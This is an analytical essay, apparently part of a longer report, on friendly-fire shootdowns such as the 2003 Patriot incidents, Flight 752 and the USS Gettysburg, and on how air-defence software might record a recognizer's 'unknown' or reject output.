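A reject option might have prevented the mistake, although the inquiry did not discuss one. The Tornado's path fitted a landing aircraft at least as well as a missile, so software that compared the two could have returned an ambiguity reject. A novelty reject would have been less certain, because a distance test built around the same worldwide collection of missiles would probably have accepted the Tornado as a missile too. The designers would have had to tighten the missile class first.

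The label mattered more here than on the Vincennes because the permission to fire depended on it. The battery could engage an anti-radiation missile in self-defense, but it was not generally assigned to shoot at aircraft. If the display had shown an unidentified aircraft, no rule would have obviously allowed the crew to fire unless they judged that it was about to attack them. Of the four cases, this is the one in which an "unknown" label would most likely have saved the aircraft. But that label would also have increased the risk from a real missile, which could have destroyed the radar while the crew waited for a clearer identification.

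Waiting might also have worked without any software change, because the Ministry of Defence found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Sources disagree about how long the crew had. The ministry gives about one minute, and FlightGlobal, an aviation news service, gives less than a minute, with up to 50 tracks to monitor. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report for the US Army, gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the missile label to the Tornado's destruction. Some of these figures may measure different things, such as the time left after the crew noticed the symbol. The crew could have made another check in a full minute, but would have had to rely on the label if they had only ten seconds.

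### Two missing IFF replies and a battery working alone

US Central Command blamed a failure of the Tornado's transponder. Its investigators found that the missile crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within existing rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Ministry of Defence agreed that the transponder had a fault and that an encrypted Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. But it treated the fault as one of several contributory factors, along with the missile criteria, the rules of engagement, the crew's training and route planning.

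Ground crew had tested the IFF transponder before takeoff. It most likely failed to respond because of a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The aircrew did not know it wasn't working, so they could not follow the procedure for returning without IFF. The inquiry's reviewer therefore recommended that a controller test every aircraft's IFF after takeoff and that the Tornado's cockpit warning cover every type of IFF failure.

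All coalition aircraft in Iraq also used Mode 1, an unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery's equipment. The inquiry suspected that poor communications were the reason. The battery's main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry thought a crew with that picture would have been more likely to recognize a friendly aircraft without a working IFF. The Mode 1 codes alone might not have helped, because a power failure in the transponder could have disabled both modes.

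The Defense Science Board found that this isolation was more widespread. Patriot, AWACS and Aegis largely lacked the links and software to share and match their tracks, although planners tended to assume that the systems did this routinely. A reject output is much less useful to an isolated battery, because the crew cannot ask anyone else when its own system fails to identify an aircraft.

### A missile track with no missile behind it

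On 2 April a Patriot missile hit a US Navy F/A-18. The pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and died instantly (The Register, 2004). According to the Defense Science Board and Hawley's 2007 report, the Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

Ten years later the same researcher gave a different explanation. Hawley (2017) wrote in *Patriot Wars* that radio interference had created a false ballistic missile track where there was nothing. The interceptor flew toward it, switched on its seeker, found no missile and locked onto the F/A-18, which happened to be nearby. The Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents, so it is unclear from the public record which account is right.

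If the system misread a real aircraft, a better classifier or a reject option could have helped. If there was no object, the fault lay in the data, and the right safeguard would have been a check on the quality of the track, such as whether a second radar also detected the supposed missile. An "unknown" label might still have helped by making the crew pause, provided the system did not fire automatically.

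The system fired by itself. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a launch. When the false track appeared, an officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Doctrine separates permission to prepare from permission to fire, and Hawley writes that the officer wanted only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the order also allowed them to fire, and the first available launcher did so as soon as it was ready.

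An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley considered this unfair hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force then withdrew the batteries' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defense, and they launched no more Patriots in the campaign. The new rule would have prevented both shootdowns, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, and it was lucky that no more came.

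In a third incident, the pilot of an American aircraft mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. Press reports at the time said the aircraft was an F-16 and the pilot was responding to the battery's radar. The Defense Science Board confirmed the attack in its public summary but did not say how the battery had labeled the aircraft, so there is no firm evidence that the software had classified it as a threat.

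### Why crews trusted Patriot's labels

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the system from the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American defense against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers expected it to be used in a nuclear war, at the edge of space, where there would be few friendly aircraft to hit. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among all kinds of air traffic. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but changed its mind after the mode seemed to work against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war.

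Patriot had misclassified tracks in a series of operational tests, according to Hawley's 2007 report. Designers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and crews were not taught about it in training. The Army assumed that operators would catch the errors but never tested whether they could. Training consisted largely of routine drills and taught operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. An Army board concluded that crews with so little training should not have been operating such a deadly weapon.

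A crew with this training has little reason to question a missile symbol, because they are told that the system does not confuse aircraft with missiles and they see few false alarms in practice. This fits the experimental finding that people follow wrong advice more readily when an aid is consistently accurate. It also suggests that a reject output could help keep crews from regarding the system as infallible, because they would sometimes see it leave a track unidentified.

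The automation did have successes. Patriot fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas it protected, and the Defense Science Board counted eight certain interceptions and one probable. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The board considered largely automatic operation suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended giving operators more control.

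Hawley came to doubt that this would be enough. People are bad at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in correctly within seconds. The general in charge of the Army's air defense school described the job as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. Hawley wrote that an automated system with a badly trained crew is effectively fully automatic, and that even good training may not make people dependable supervisors. In 2006, the Army tested improved software with a larger command post meant to help crews understand the situation better. Simulated friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still far too common.

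After 2003 the Army began teaching crews that the system can be wrong and how to question its classifications. This training helps only if the system shows the basis for a label. If a crew sees a missile symbol but isn't shown that the criteria are broad or that the label is partly based on the missing IFF reply, it may count the missing reply twice by treating it as separate confirmation.

### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

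On 8 January 2020 an Iranian air defense unit fired two missiles at a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran for Kyiv, and all 176 people on board died. A few hours earlier Iran had launched ballistic missiles at bases in Iraq that housed American troops, and its air defenses were expecting retaliation. The government had not closed the airspace. For three days it denied that a missile was involved. The head of the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force then said the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide.

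Iran's civil aviation investigators gave a fuller explanation in their final report of March 2021. The unit had moved during the night, and its crew failed to realign the system with north afterward. Directions on its display were off by 105 degrees, so an airliner climbing away from the airport appeared to be approaching from the southwest. The operator reported the target, but the message did not reach the command center. When no answer came, the operator classified the target as a threat and fired. According to the investigators' timeline, this took more than ten seconds but less than a minute.

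The rule here was the opposite of the one that applied to the Tornado. By the Iranian account, an operator who could not reach the command center had no permission to fire, whatever the label on the track. Labeling the track "unknown" would therefore not have changed what the rules allowed, but it could have influenced the operator, who seems to have broken procedure because they believed an attack was under way.

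Canada, which lost 55 citizens and 30 permanent residents, rejected much of this account. Its transportation safety board objected that the Iranian investigators had described what happened without explaining why. A Canadian government forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a deliberate plan to shoot down an airliner, and agreed that the operator had probably mistaken the aircraft for a hostile target. But it did not accept that a misaligned radar and a failed message fully explained the shootdown. The team said the operator had other information that should have shown the target was not a missile, and blamed senior officials for recklessness in running the air defenses and keeping the airspace open. Iran dismissed the findings as political.

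Both sides describe an operator who misidentified the aircraft and fired without approval. They disagree mainly about how far up the chain of command the responsibility goes. Neither team could independently check the 105-degree error, because the Iranian investigators had to rely on what their own armed forces told them and the Canadian investigators had no access to the unit or its crew.

If the error was real, a recognizer with a reject option might not have detected it. A target on a plausible course toward the city at an ordinary speed looks familiar, so a distance test would have had little basis for rejecting it. Comparing the display with something at a known position, such as the airport or another radar's tracks, would have revealed the fault. Civil controllers had coordinated the departure with the military, so somebody in the defense network knew an airliner was taking off, and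 the operator needed that information far more than a better label.

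## Investigations in which a friendly identity was missing or wrongly assumed

On a December night in 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two friendly jets that were marked "unknown" on their screens. The jets were US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles launched by the Houthis, the Iran-backed force in Yemen that had been attacking ships in the Red Sea. The cruiser hit one jet, whose two aviators ejected and survived, and narrowly missed the other.

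The Navy released its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames too little joint training, poor cohesion across the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning the crew did not press their doubts on the captain. This summary omits the equipment faults, which feature heavily in the 152-page report described by Air Force Times. Censors removed more from that report than from the three others released that day, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*. Much of the public account therefore comes from reporters who quoted the report and from officers who briefed them.

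### From friend to unknown to missile

The Air Force Times account allows a partial timeline. The shots came at about 2:25 in the morning, local time, on 22 December.

| Time (GMT, 21 December) | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches planned strikes on Yemen |
| About 6 p.m. to just after 9 p.m. | Link 16, the data network that connects the ships and jets, is down |
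| Later that evening | The jets head back to the carrier, and the Gettysburg's crew see two of them as "unknown" |
| 11:25 p.m. | A lawyer on the strike group's staff sees blue, the color for friendly forces, on a track previously identified as a cruise missile. A voice on the radio says, "Stop shooting at us" |
| By 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg has fired one missile at each jet |
| Almost 11:30 p.m. | The strike group's battle watch captain has still not ordered the cruiser to stop |

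The public accounts give no time for the most important change, from "unknown" to "missile". They explain better why the crew lacked a friendly label. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that, as the jets came back, a helicopter landing on the cruiser reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar, and both the ship's IFF and the radar on an E-2D Hawkeye surveillance aircraft malfunctioned. The crew were also changing shifts, and the incoming operators did not know about the IFF fault, as The Washington Times (2025) reports.

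The cruiser's IFF had been failing for some time. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, operators told investigators that the display showed stale replies, left out Mode 5 replies and did not match replies with tracks from the network that combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. Link 16, which friendly aircraft use to broadcast their position and identity automatically, had also been unreliable for weeks. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the cruiser had a fault in the system for handling those broadcasts.

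The crew could not rely on the flight schedule either. The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes, and The Aviationist quotes a finding that the ship's watch team did not understand the timing or how the jets would return. The Houthis then responded sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned strike jets to air defense, which surprised the cruiser's captain. By the time the jets came back, observers on the Gettysburg believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

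Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, had given a more detailed and less official account months earlier in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He relied partly on unnamed people with knowledge of the case. In his account, at least one operator on the Gettysburg did receive a valid Mode 5 reply from the jet. The ship then shut down part of its radar for the helicopter. When the radar found the jet again, an operator identified it as a "Vampire", the code word for an incoming hostile missile.

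If Eyer is right, the ship had the correct identity and lost it. A radar that stops detecting an aircraft may later report it as a new track, which will not have the old identity unless the software or an operator connects the two. The aircraft can then appear as "unknown" even though someone identified it a few minutes earlier.

Eyer also reports that another operator recognized the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to send the result, but the message got stuck in the ship's computer system and did not reach the captain. A recognizer provides this kind of evidence, and to the captain, a lost answer would look the same as a recognizer declining to answer. Designers can avoid this by having the display show whether a sensor has sent no result or has sent "no name".

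The cruiser had one more safeguard. Eyer writes that its missile system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before every shot and blocks the shot if it receives a valid reply. NATO is right to treat such a query as a last chance to identify a friend, but that night the check was not independent, because it relied on the same IFF equipment that had already failed to show that the jets were friendly.

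### When silence looks like a threat

The crew appear to have treated the absence of friendly signs as evidence of an enemy. How much a missing reply should count depends on whether the ship can receive replies at all. As an invented example, suppose one contact in ten is a missile and the other nine are friendly jets. Missiles never reply, and when the ship's IFF works properly, 2 percent of friendly jets also fail to reply because of faults on the jets.

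| Condition of the ship's IFF | Friendly jets that show no reply | Chance that a contact with no reply is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 2% | 85% |
| Losing half of all replies | 51% | 18% |
| Not working | 100% | 10% |

When the IFF has failed completely, no contact replies, so the lack of a reply is not evidence of a missile, and the chance that a contact is one stays at 10 percent. A crew that thinks the IFF works will put that chance at 85 percent. Investigators found this kind of mistake on the Gettysburg, where the crew had an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

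A second silent system makes the mistake worse. Suppose a working Link 16 fails to show 5 percent of friendly jets. A crew who believe that both systems are working, and that they miss friendly jets independently, will multiply likelihood ratios of 50 and 20 and be 99 percent sure that a contact missing from both is a missile. If both systems are down, the probability is still 10 percent.

The failures may well have had a common cause. Eyer blames faults in one part of the Aegis software, where Link 16 position reports, Mode 5 replies and electronic warfare messages could all get stuck.

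The belief that all friendly aircraft had landed was even more dangerous. It lowers the share of contacts assumed to be friendly jets in the calculation from nine in ten to zero, so anything still flying toward the ship must be an enemy or a stray civilian. An operator who is certain of this will probably dismiss even good evidence of a friend as an equipment error. An accurate count of the jets still in the air would have corrected the belief without IFF.

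When an aircraft doesn't answer an IFF query, crews can also query one they already know to be friendly, such as the Hawkeye. If that aircraft doesn't reply either, the fault is probably on the ship. On the Gettysburg, this test might have misled the crew, because the IFF failed intermittently and sometimes displayed old replies as if they were current.

### What the crew could have known

Naval investigators did not accept the equipment as an excuse and concluded that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The Washington Times mentions "multiple data points" that should have shown the aircraft were friendly. Breaking Defense adds that the crew relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's systems. The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", but accepted that earlier decisions, some outside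 the captain's control, had limited the options.

A jet preparing to land on a carrier slows down, which a cruise missile attacking a ship does not need to do. But the public accounts do not include the speeds and heights on the cruiser's screens, so outsiders cannot judge how clearly the tracks differed from those of missiles. It is also easier to see that the evidence pointed to a friendly aircraft when all of it has been gathered in one place. That night, an operator whose message had gotten stuck had some of it, the staff on the carrier had some, and some was on radio circuits that not everyone could hear.

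Others in the strike group knew the jet was friendly. Eyer writes that at least one person on the carrier said so over the air defense radio, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it. TWZ reports that calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored. Task & Purpose reports a finding that the admiral in charge should have stopped the shot at the second jet. The timeline leaves at most about a minute to stop it, so the admiral's staff would have had to react almost at once to the radio call.

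The Aviationist states that no mechanical failures contributed to the event, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the IFF malfunction. TWZ quotes the investigators as counting the deficient IFF and the Link 16 problem among the circumstances. The investigators probably meant that the crew could have avoided firing despite the faults, not that the faults played no part.

Poor preparation made the faults harder to overcome. The Gettysburg had operated with the strike group for only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. Before the deployment, a shortage of refueling ships had cut a planned ten-day group exercise to two days. Business Insider adds that the crew may have been tired and that there seemed to be confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended.

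The label "unknown" was accurate given what the crew's equipment showed, but the cruiser still fired at the jets. Eyer says the ships were under orders to shoot anything not positively identified as friendly, which is how weapons free is worded. If so, the crew might have been allowed to fire at the jets without calling them missiles. The investigators still judged the shots wrong, so any permission to fire on unknown tracks did not excuse the crew from using their other evidence.

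The Navy later found the IFF fault on ships other than the Gettysburg, and not only on cruisers. In December 2025 a Navy officer told reporters that the fault was "across the board" and that contractors were correcting the software throughout the fleet. By then the Navy had spent more than $55 million to address deficiencies in Aegis and had begun 15 training initiatives. The officer said the work was continuing. Better software should make missing replies rarer, but crews will still need a warning when the system stops receiving them.

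### Two Black Hawks over northern Iraq

A friendly label disappeared in a similar way on 14 April 1994, when two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were carrying American, allied and Kurdish officials for Operation Provide Comfort, which protected the region's Kurds and enforced a no-fly zone against Iraqi aircraft.

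The crew of an AWACS radar aircraft had been tracking the Black Hawks as friendly. The radar lost the helicopters when they flew among mountains, and a controller removed the friendly symbol, apparently believing they had landed. The F-15s were supposed to be the first aircraft into the zone each day, searching it before others followed, so their pilots had no reason to expect friendly helicopters ahead of them. When the lead pilot reported a radar contact, the controller replied that the area was clear on the AWACS screen, which could easily be taken as confirmation that no friendly aircraft was there.

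Both pilots queried the helicopters by IFF. The Black Hawks were transmitting a Mode 1 code meant for outside the zone, because their crews did not know that a different code applied inside it. When the lead pilot tried Mode 4, a friendly reply appeared for about a second and then vanished. A second attempt got no reply. Air Force investigators never established for certain why Mode 4 failed.

The pilot could have treated the brief reply as a reason to doubt that the helicopter was Iraqi, since an Iraqi helicopter should not have produced a valid Mode 4 reply. The pilot seems to have given more weight to the later silence, although it was much weaker evidence.

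In addition to using IFF, the F-15 pilots flew past the helicopters to identify them by sight, as a cautious rule for unknown aircraft would require. The lead pilot wavered between two Soviet-designed types, the Hip and the Hind, and settled on the Hind. The wingman radioed only that two helicopters were in sight, and the lead pilot took this as agreement about the type. Each pilot then shot down one helicopter, about eight minutes after the first radar report.

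The pilots making the visual check were like a recognizer with an incomplete library, because their training had not prepared them for Black Hawks carrying external fuel tanks on short wings. The added wings and tanks made the helicopters look more like Hinds. Once the pilots had ruled out friendly helicopters, they were choosing between two enemy types. Neither was correct, but the missing IFF reply and the empty AWACS screen had made that seem unlikely.

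Meanwhile, an AWACS controller had started a new track near the helicopters and marked it "unknown, pending, unevaluated". The description was fair, although it combined labels that today's standard separates. It did not protect the helicopters, because the controller neither used it to stop the attack nor told the pilots that the contact still needed checking.

Congressional auditors who reviewed the Air Force's investigation in 1997 thought it had omitted an important fact, that operation guidance required the pilots to report an unknown aircraft to the senior officer aboard the AWACS. The investigators had also repeated that officer's mistaken statement that the crew had no authority to stop the engagement. The crew had time to use that authority, because the helicopters were slow and posed no immediate danger to the fighters, which could have circled nearby while someone made another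 check.

### Losses in 2026

Less is known about the friendly-fire losses in the war with Iran. On 2 March 2026, days after the war began, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, attributes the losses to Kuwaiti air defenses. That attribution does not establish what label the jets had or why anyone thought they were hostile.

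New Lines Magazine considered two possible shooters, a Kuwaiti fighter and a Patriot battery. It also asked whether all three jets had failed to answer IFF queries or whether the people or software receiving the replies were at fault. Separate faults on the three jets seem unlikely. If each transponder independently had a 2 percent chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 125,000. A shared cause is far more plausible, such as wrong codes, a fault in the Kuwaiti equipment, or a crew that fired without a proper query, but this reasoning does not show which occurred.

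An F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and the findings are still preliminary. Two days later, US Central Command assessed that the pilot had ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft" (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). The command said a full investigation was under way and the pilot was in good condition.

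An unnamed American official told Toropin that US forces had fired on the jet, but Slayton notes that it was unclear whether anything had hit it directly. DeCamp (2026), in *US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire*, cites a New York Times report that investigators' leading theory was a shot from another F-16. The main alternative then was an Iranian missile, but Central Command's later assessment suggests that this was not the cause. Iran's military had already blamed an American misidentification. None of these accounts establishes whether the shooter had labeled the jet as unknown, hostile or a drone.

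On the day of the assessment, the Pentagon's chief spokesman also announced that the department would replace the term "friendly fire" with "Incorrect Targeting". The new term seems a poor fit for some of these cases, because a crew can aim where they intended and still be wrong about what the target is. Researchers will now need to search official records for both terms to find such incidents.

### The drone at Tower 22

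Crews can also make the opposite mistake and assume that an attacker is friendly. Early reports suggested that the defenders of Tower 22 in Jordan mistook the drone that killed three US soldiers there on 28 January 2024 for a friendly one.

An unnamed defense official gave another early explanation, that the attacking drone may have flown too low for the base to detect. Neither explanation came from a completed investigation, and they describe different failures. If the defenders saw the drone and assumed it was theirs, they misidentified it as friendly. If they never saw it, they had no track to label, and a better rule for unknown aircraft would not have helped.

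If the first explanation is right, the mistake at Tower 22 was nearly the reverse of the one on the Gettysburg. People on the cruiser took an unidentified aircraft for an enemy because they thought no friendly aircraft were still in the air. At Tower 22, people were expecting a friendly drone and may have taken an unidentified one for it. A schedule can lead to either mistake unless someone matches each expected aircraft to one particular track. If a base expects one drone and its radar shows two, at least one of them needs another explanation, but the count alone doesn't show which.

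A rule that protects unknown tracks may increase this risk if crews start to regard "unknown" as "probably ours". A crew holding fire for another check keeps trying to identify the aircraft, whereas assuming it is friendly gives them a reason to stop.

### Why shootdowns cannot give a rate

Investigators can show how a particular mistake happened. In the Gettysburg case, they could work out which safeguards failed from operators' statements and a record of when people fired or spoke. One well-documented case is enough to prove that an "unknown" label can be followed by a shot at a friend, or that a silent IFF can mislead a crew, but not to show how often this happens.

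Investigations usually start because something went wrong, so they rarely cover cases in which a crew labels a friendly jet unknown, checks it again and lets it land. The same shootdown could have been the only mistake among 100 unknown tracks or among 100,000. An investigator would find the same faulty equipment and confused crew in both cases, but the danger to a friendly aircraft labelled unknown would be a thousand times greater in the first.

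Investigations of mistaken shootdowns cannot show on their own which label is safer for friendly aircraft, because they leave out the friendly aircraft that were not shot down. Suppose that investigators study ten mistaken shootdowns and find that crews had labeled eight of the aircraft as threats and two as unknown. If crews had labeled a total of 80 friendly aircraft as threats and 20 as unknown, the shootdown rate would be 10 percent for both labels. If they had instead labeled 2,000 as unknown, the rate for that label would be 0.1 percent, making it much safer.

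Faulty IFF can make a friendly-fire mistake more likely without usually causing one. The Gettysburg had been having IFF trouble for weeks without shooting down a friendly jet, and the Navy found the software fault across its fleet. TWZ quotes an officer who put the number of warships in the sustained fighting at more than 30, and Air Force Times reports more than 200 Houthi attempts to engage Navy forces since October 2023. Most of these encounters did not end in a friendly-fire loss. To measure the effect of faulty IFF, analysts would need to compare nights when it worked with nights when it did not.

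Counting the failures is difficult because the total depends on what is counted. Central Command's original announcement mentioned one jet, but the cruiser had fired at two and targeted a third without firing. The total for that night is therefore one by aircraft lost, two by shots and three by aircraft targeted. A list of aircraft lost would also leave out the German frigate that fired at an American drone in February 2024, although its crew had made the same kind of error. The frigate missed because of a technical malfunction in its radar, according to Business Insider.

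Investigators sometimes collect part of the information needed to work out how often crews handle unknown tracks safely. The inquiry into Iran Air Flight 655, for example, counted the aircraft that American ships had challenged in the previous month. This gave some idea of what crews normally met, but the inquiry did not calculate a rate of safe handling.

A navy could estimate that rate from its own recordings. Reviewers would draw unknown tracks at random, establish what each aircraft was, and note whether the crew fired, prepared to fire or let it pass. If they checked 3,000 friendly aircraft that had been labeled unknown and found that crews had fired at none of them, they could be about 95 percent confident that the rate was below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate the chance of finding no shots is about 5 percent. The sample would have to include enough tracks from actual raids, since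 3,000 quiet passages would be weak evidence of how a crew behaves an hour after shooting at missiles.

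## Ways of entering a reject into a track's identity

The recognizer has returned a reject instead of identifying the aircraft off the port, and the ship's software has to record it. Designers have at least five options. The software can reset the track to unknown, return it to pending, log the reject as no evidence, use it in a probability calculation, or show it in a separate field beside the identity. The choice can determine whether the crew may fire, because the weapons control status depends on the label.

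Suppose the recognizer declines to name an aircraft within seconds of detection, before the crew has sent an IFF query, so the track is still pending. It also declines to name a second aircraft, which the crew has already labeled a friend after a valid IFF reply.

| Design | New aircraft, weapons free | New aircraft, weapons tight | Aircraft already labeled friend | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
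| Reset to unknown | May fire | May not fire | Becomes unknown and loses its protection under weapons free | Friendly aircraft lose correct labels |
| Return to pending | May fire on the bare wording | May not fire | Becomes pending and loses its protection under weapons free | The crew repeats checks that have already failed |
| Log as no evidence | May fire on the bare wording | May not fire | Stays a friend | The crew misses a useful warning |
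| Calculate a probability | May fire unless the result is "friend" | May fire only if the result is "hostile" | Stays a friend if the earlier evidence is strong | Outdated reject rates produce the wrong label |
| Show in a separate field | May fire on the bare wording | May not fire | Stays a friend, with a note | The crew ignores the note or reads it as a threat |

For the new aircraft, four of the five designs lead to the same permissions. The designs differ much more for an aircraft that already has a label.

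### Changing the label or leaving it alone

Resetting a track to unknown after a reject erases more correct labels than the other methods do. On the hypothetical quiet day, 180 of 200 tracks would be friendly and the recognizer would reject 10 percent of them, so 18 friendly aircraft would become unknown. If the software reset a track after every failed look, and the looks were independent, 65 percent of friendly tracks would lose their label at least once in ten looks.

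The same rule would help an attacker. A reject would change a track labeled hostile on good evidence to unknown, and under weapons tight the crew could no longer fire at it except in self-defense. An enemy could gain this protection just by becoming hard to recognize. The design is safer if it applies only to pending tracks, and only after the crew has tried the other checks, by which point "unknown" is accurate.

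Returning a track to pending makes sense when the software may have attached a label to the wrong aircraft. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) describes an enemy and a civilian track that cross and separate, after which nobody can tell which is which. Farrell's software gives both tracks the same mixed identity until new evidence arrives. If that evidence shows one is civilian, the software can deduce that the other is the enemy. This deduction requires that both original labels were right and that no third aircraft was involved.

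An ordinary reject is not evidence that a label has moved to another aircraft. If the software still returns the track to pending, it may prompt the crew to restart the identification matrix. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers about 13 nautical miles during each two-minute round of checks.

Logging the reject as no evidence is the right response to a technical fault, because a disconnected sensor provides no information about the aircraft. If the reject has any other cause, logging it this way assumes that the recognizer rejects friendly and hostile aircraft equally often. In the invented raid, a novelty reject was 20 times as common for hostile aircraft as for friendly ones, and this design would discard that information. It would also leave a mistaken friend label unchallenged, which would matter if a base had identified an attacking drone as its own.

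### NATO's combining process

NATO has a standard method for the probability calculation, STANAG 4162. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009) is an edition that the alliance has since replaced. Two engineers at the German firm IABG described a prototype based on an earlier draft. Stroscher and Schneider, in *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, report trying it with simulated and live data in a German air defense control center. A later account by an Airbus engineer, Bodenmüller, in *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification*, sets out the steps:

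1. The software matches a sensor's report to a track, or opens a new one.
2. It turns the report into a declaration, such as "reply received", and looks up how likely the sensor is to make that declaration for each kind of object it can distinguish.
3. It converts these likelihoods to a common list, such as own, enemy and non-aligned forces, each divided into civil and military.
4. It multiplies the likelihoods from all the sources.
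5. It multiplies the result by the expected share of each kind of object in the area, called the force mix ratio, and rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
6. It consults a table of losses, which gives the harm from each label if the object turns out to be of each kind, and recommends the label with the lowest expected loss.

"Unknown" has its own row in the loss table, alongside friend, assumed friend, neutral, suspect and hostile. The software therefore recommends "unknown" whenever that label has the lowest loss, not only when every other label has failed.

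The process can also use a missing signal as evidence. Ships broadcast their name and position over AIS, a civilian radio system, and Bodenmüller treats "AIS not received" as a declaration with its own likelihoods. Designers could treat "ambiguity reject" and "novelty reject" the same way. In Bodenmüller's system, however, the image recognizer skips the second step because its output is already a set of probabilities for types of platform. If such a recognizer gives 99 percent to "fighter" for an object that resembles nothing in its library, the process will treat that number as strong evidence, so the distance test has to run first.

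A calculation shows how a reject would become a label. It uses the invented reject rates given earlier (10 percent for friendly aircraft, 40 percent for neutral and 50 percent for hostile) and an invented loss table with only three labels.

| Label | Loss if friendly | Loss if neutral | Loss if hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Unknown | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Hostile | 40 | 40 | 0 |

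On the quiet day, a rejected track is friendly with probability 0.667, neutral with 0.148 and hostile with 0.185. The expected loss from "unknown" is therefore 0.667 × 1 + 0.148 × 1 + 0.185 × 10, or about 2.7. The same sum for each label and situation gives:

| Situation | Friend | Unknown | Hostile | Recommended label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 6.3 | 2.7 | 32.6 | Unknown |
| Raid | 27.3 | 9.1 | 3.9 | Hostile |
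| Raid with new friendly drones | 22.0 | 7.6 | 10.9 | Unknown |

With these numbers, the best label for a reject depends on the traffic. But the recommendation in the original raid shows the danger of setting the label from a loss table. Under weapons tight, a "hostile" label permits the crew to fire, so whoever wrote the table has in effect decided that the crew may fire at aircraft the recognizer cannot name. A commander who wants to keep that decision could bar the software from going beyond "suspect" when the case against an aircraft rests mainly on a reject.

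The calculation handles existing friend labels sensibly if it accounts for how each label was assigned. Suppose that in the raid, friendly aircraft give a valid IFF reply 95 percent of the time and hostile aircraft do so 0.1 percent of the time. Leaving neutrals aside, an aircraft that replies has a 0.4 percent chance of being hostile, and a reject raises this only to about 2 percent. If the aircraft was labeled friendly because it kept to a safe-passage route, and hostile aircraft do that a tenth as often as friendly ones, a reject raises the chance from 27 to 65 percent. A friend label based on a valid IFF reply should therefore stay in place after a reject, but one based on the route needs another check.

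The main objection to the NATO process is that it requires someone to supply all these numbers. Stroscher and Schneider found that imprecise starting figures caused no problem when the sensors were well known and contributed something to the identification. That is reassuring for IFF, but much less so for a reject, because the hostile rate depends on aircraft that nobody has recorded. They also warn that live data differs from what one would expect from the specifications, and that tuning the settings requires intensive testing. Bodenmüller reports that the results met operators' expectations but, because of military secrecy, gives no figures that would let an outsider check this.

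Multiplying the likelihoods from each source also assumes that the sources are independent once the kind of object is known. A reject and an odd radar return may come from the same signal, in which case multiplying them counts the same evidence twice. The 2009 edition of the NATO standard includes a chapter on dependent sources. Software can account for this dependence only if each report records the signal it came from.

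### Dempster–Shafer theory and "cannot tell"

Alternatively, Dempster–Shafer theory lets the software assign some belief to the whole set of friend, neutral and hostile, instead of dividing all of it among the three. Belief assigned to the whole set means that the object is one of these but the evidence does not show which.

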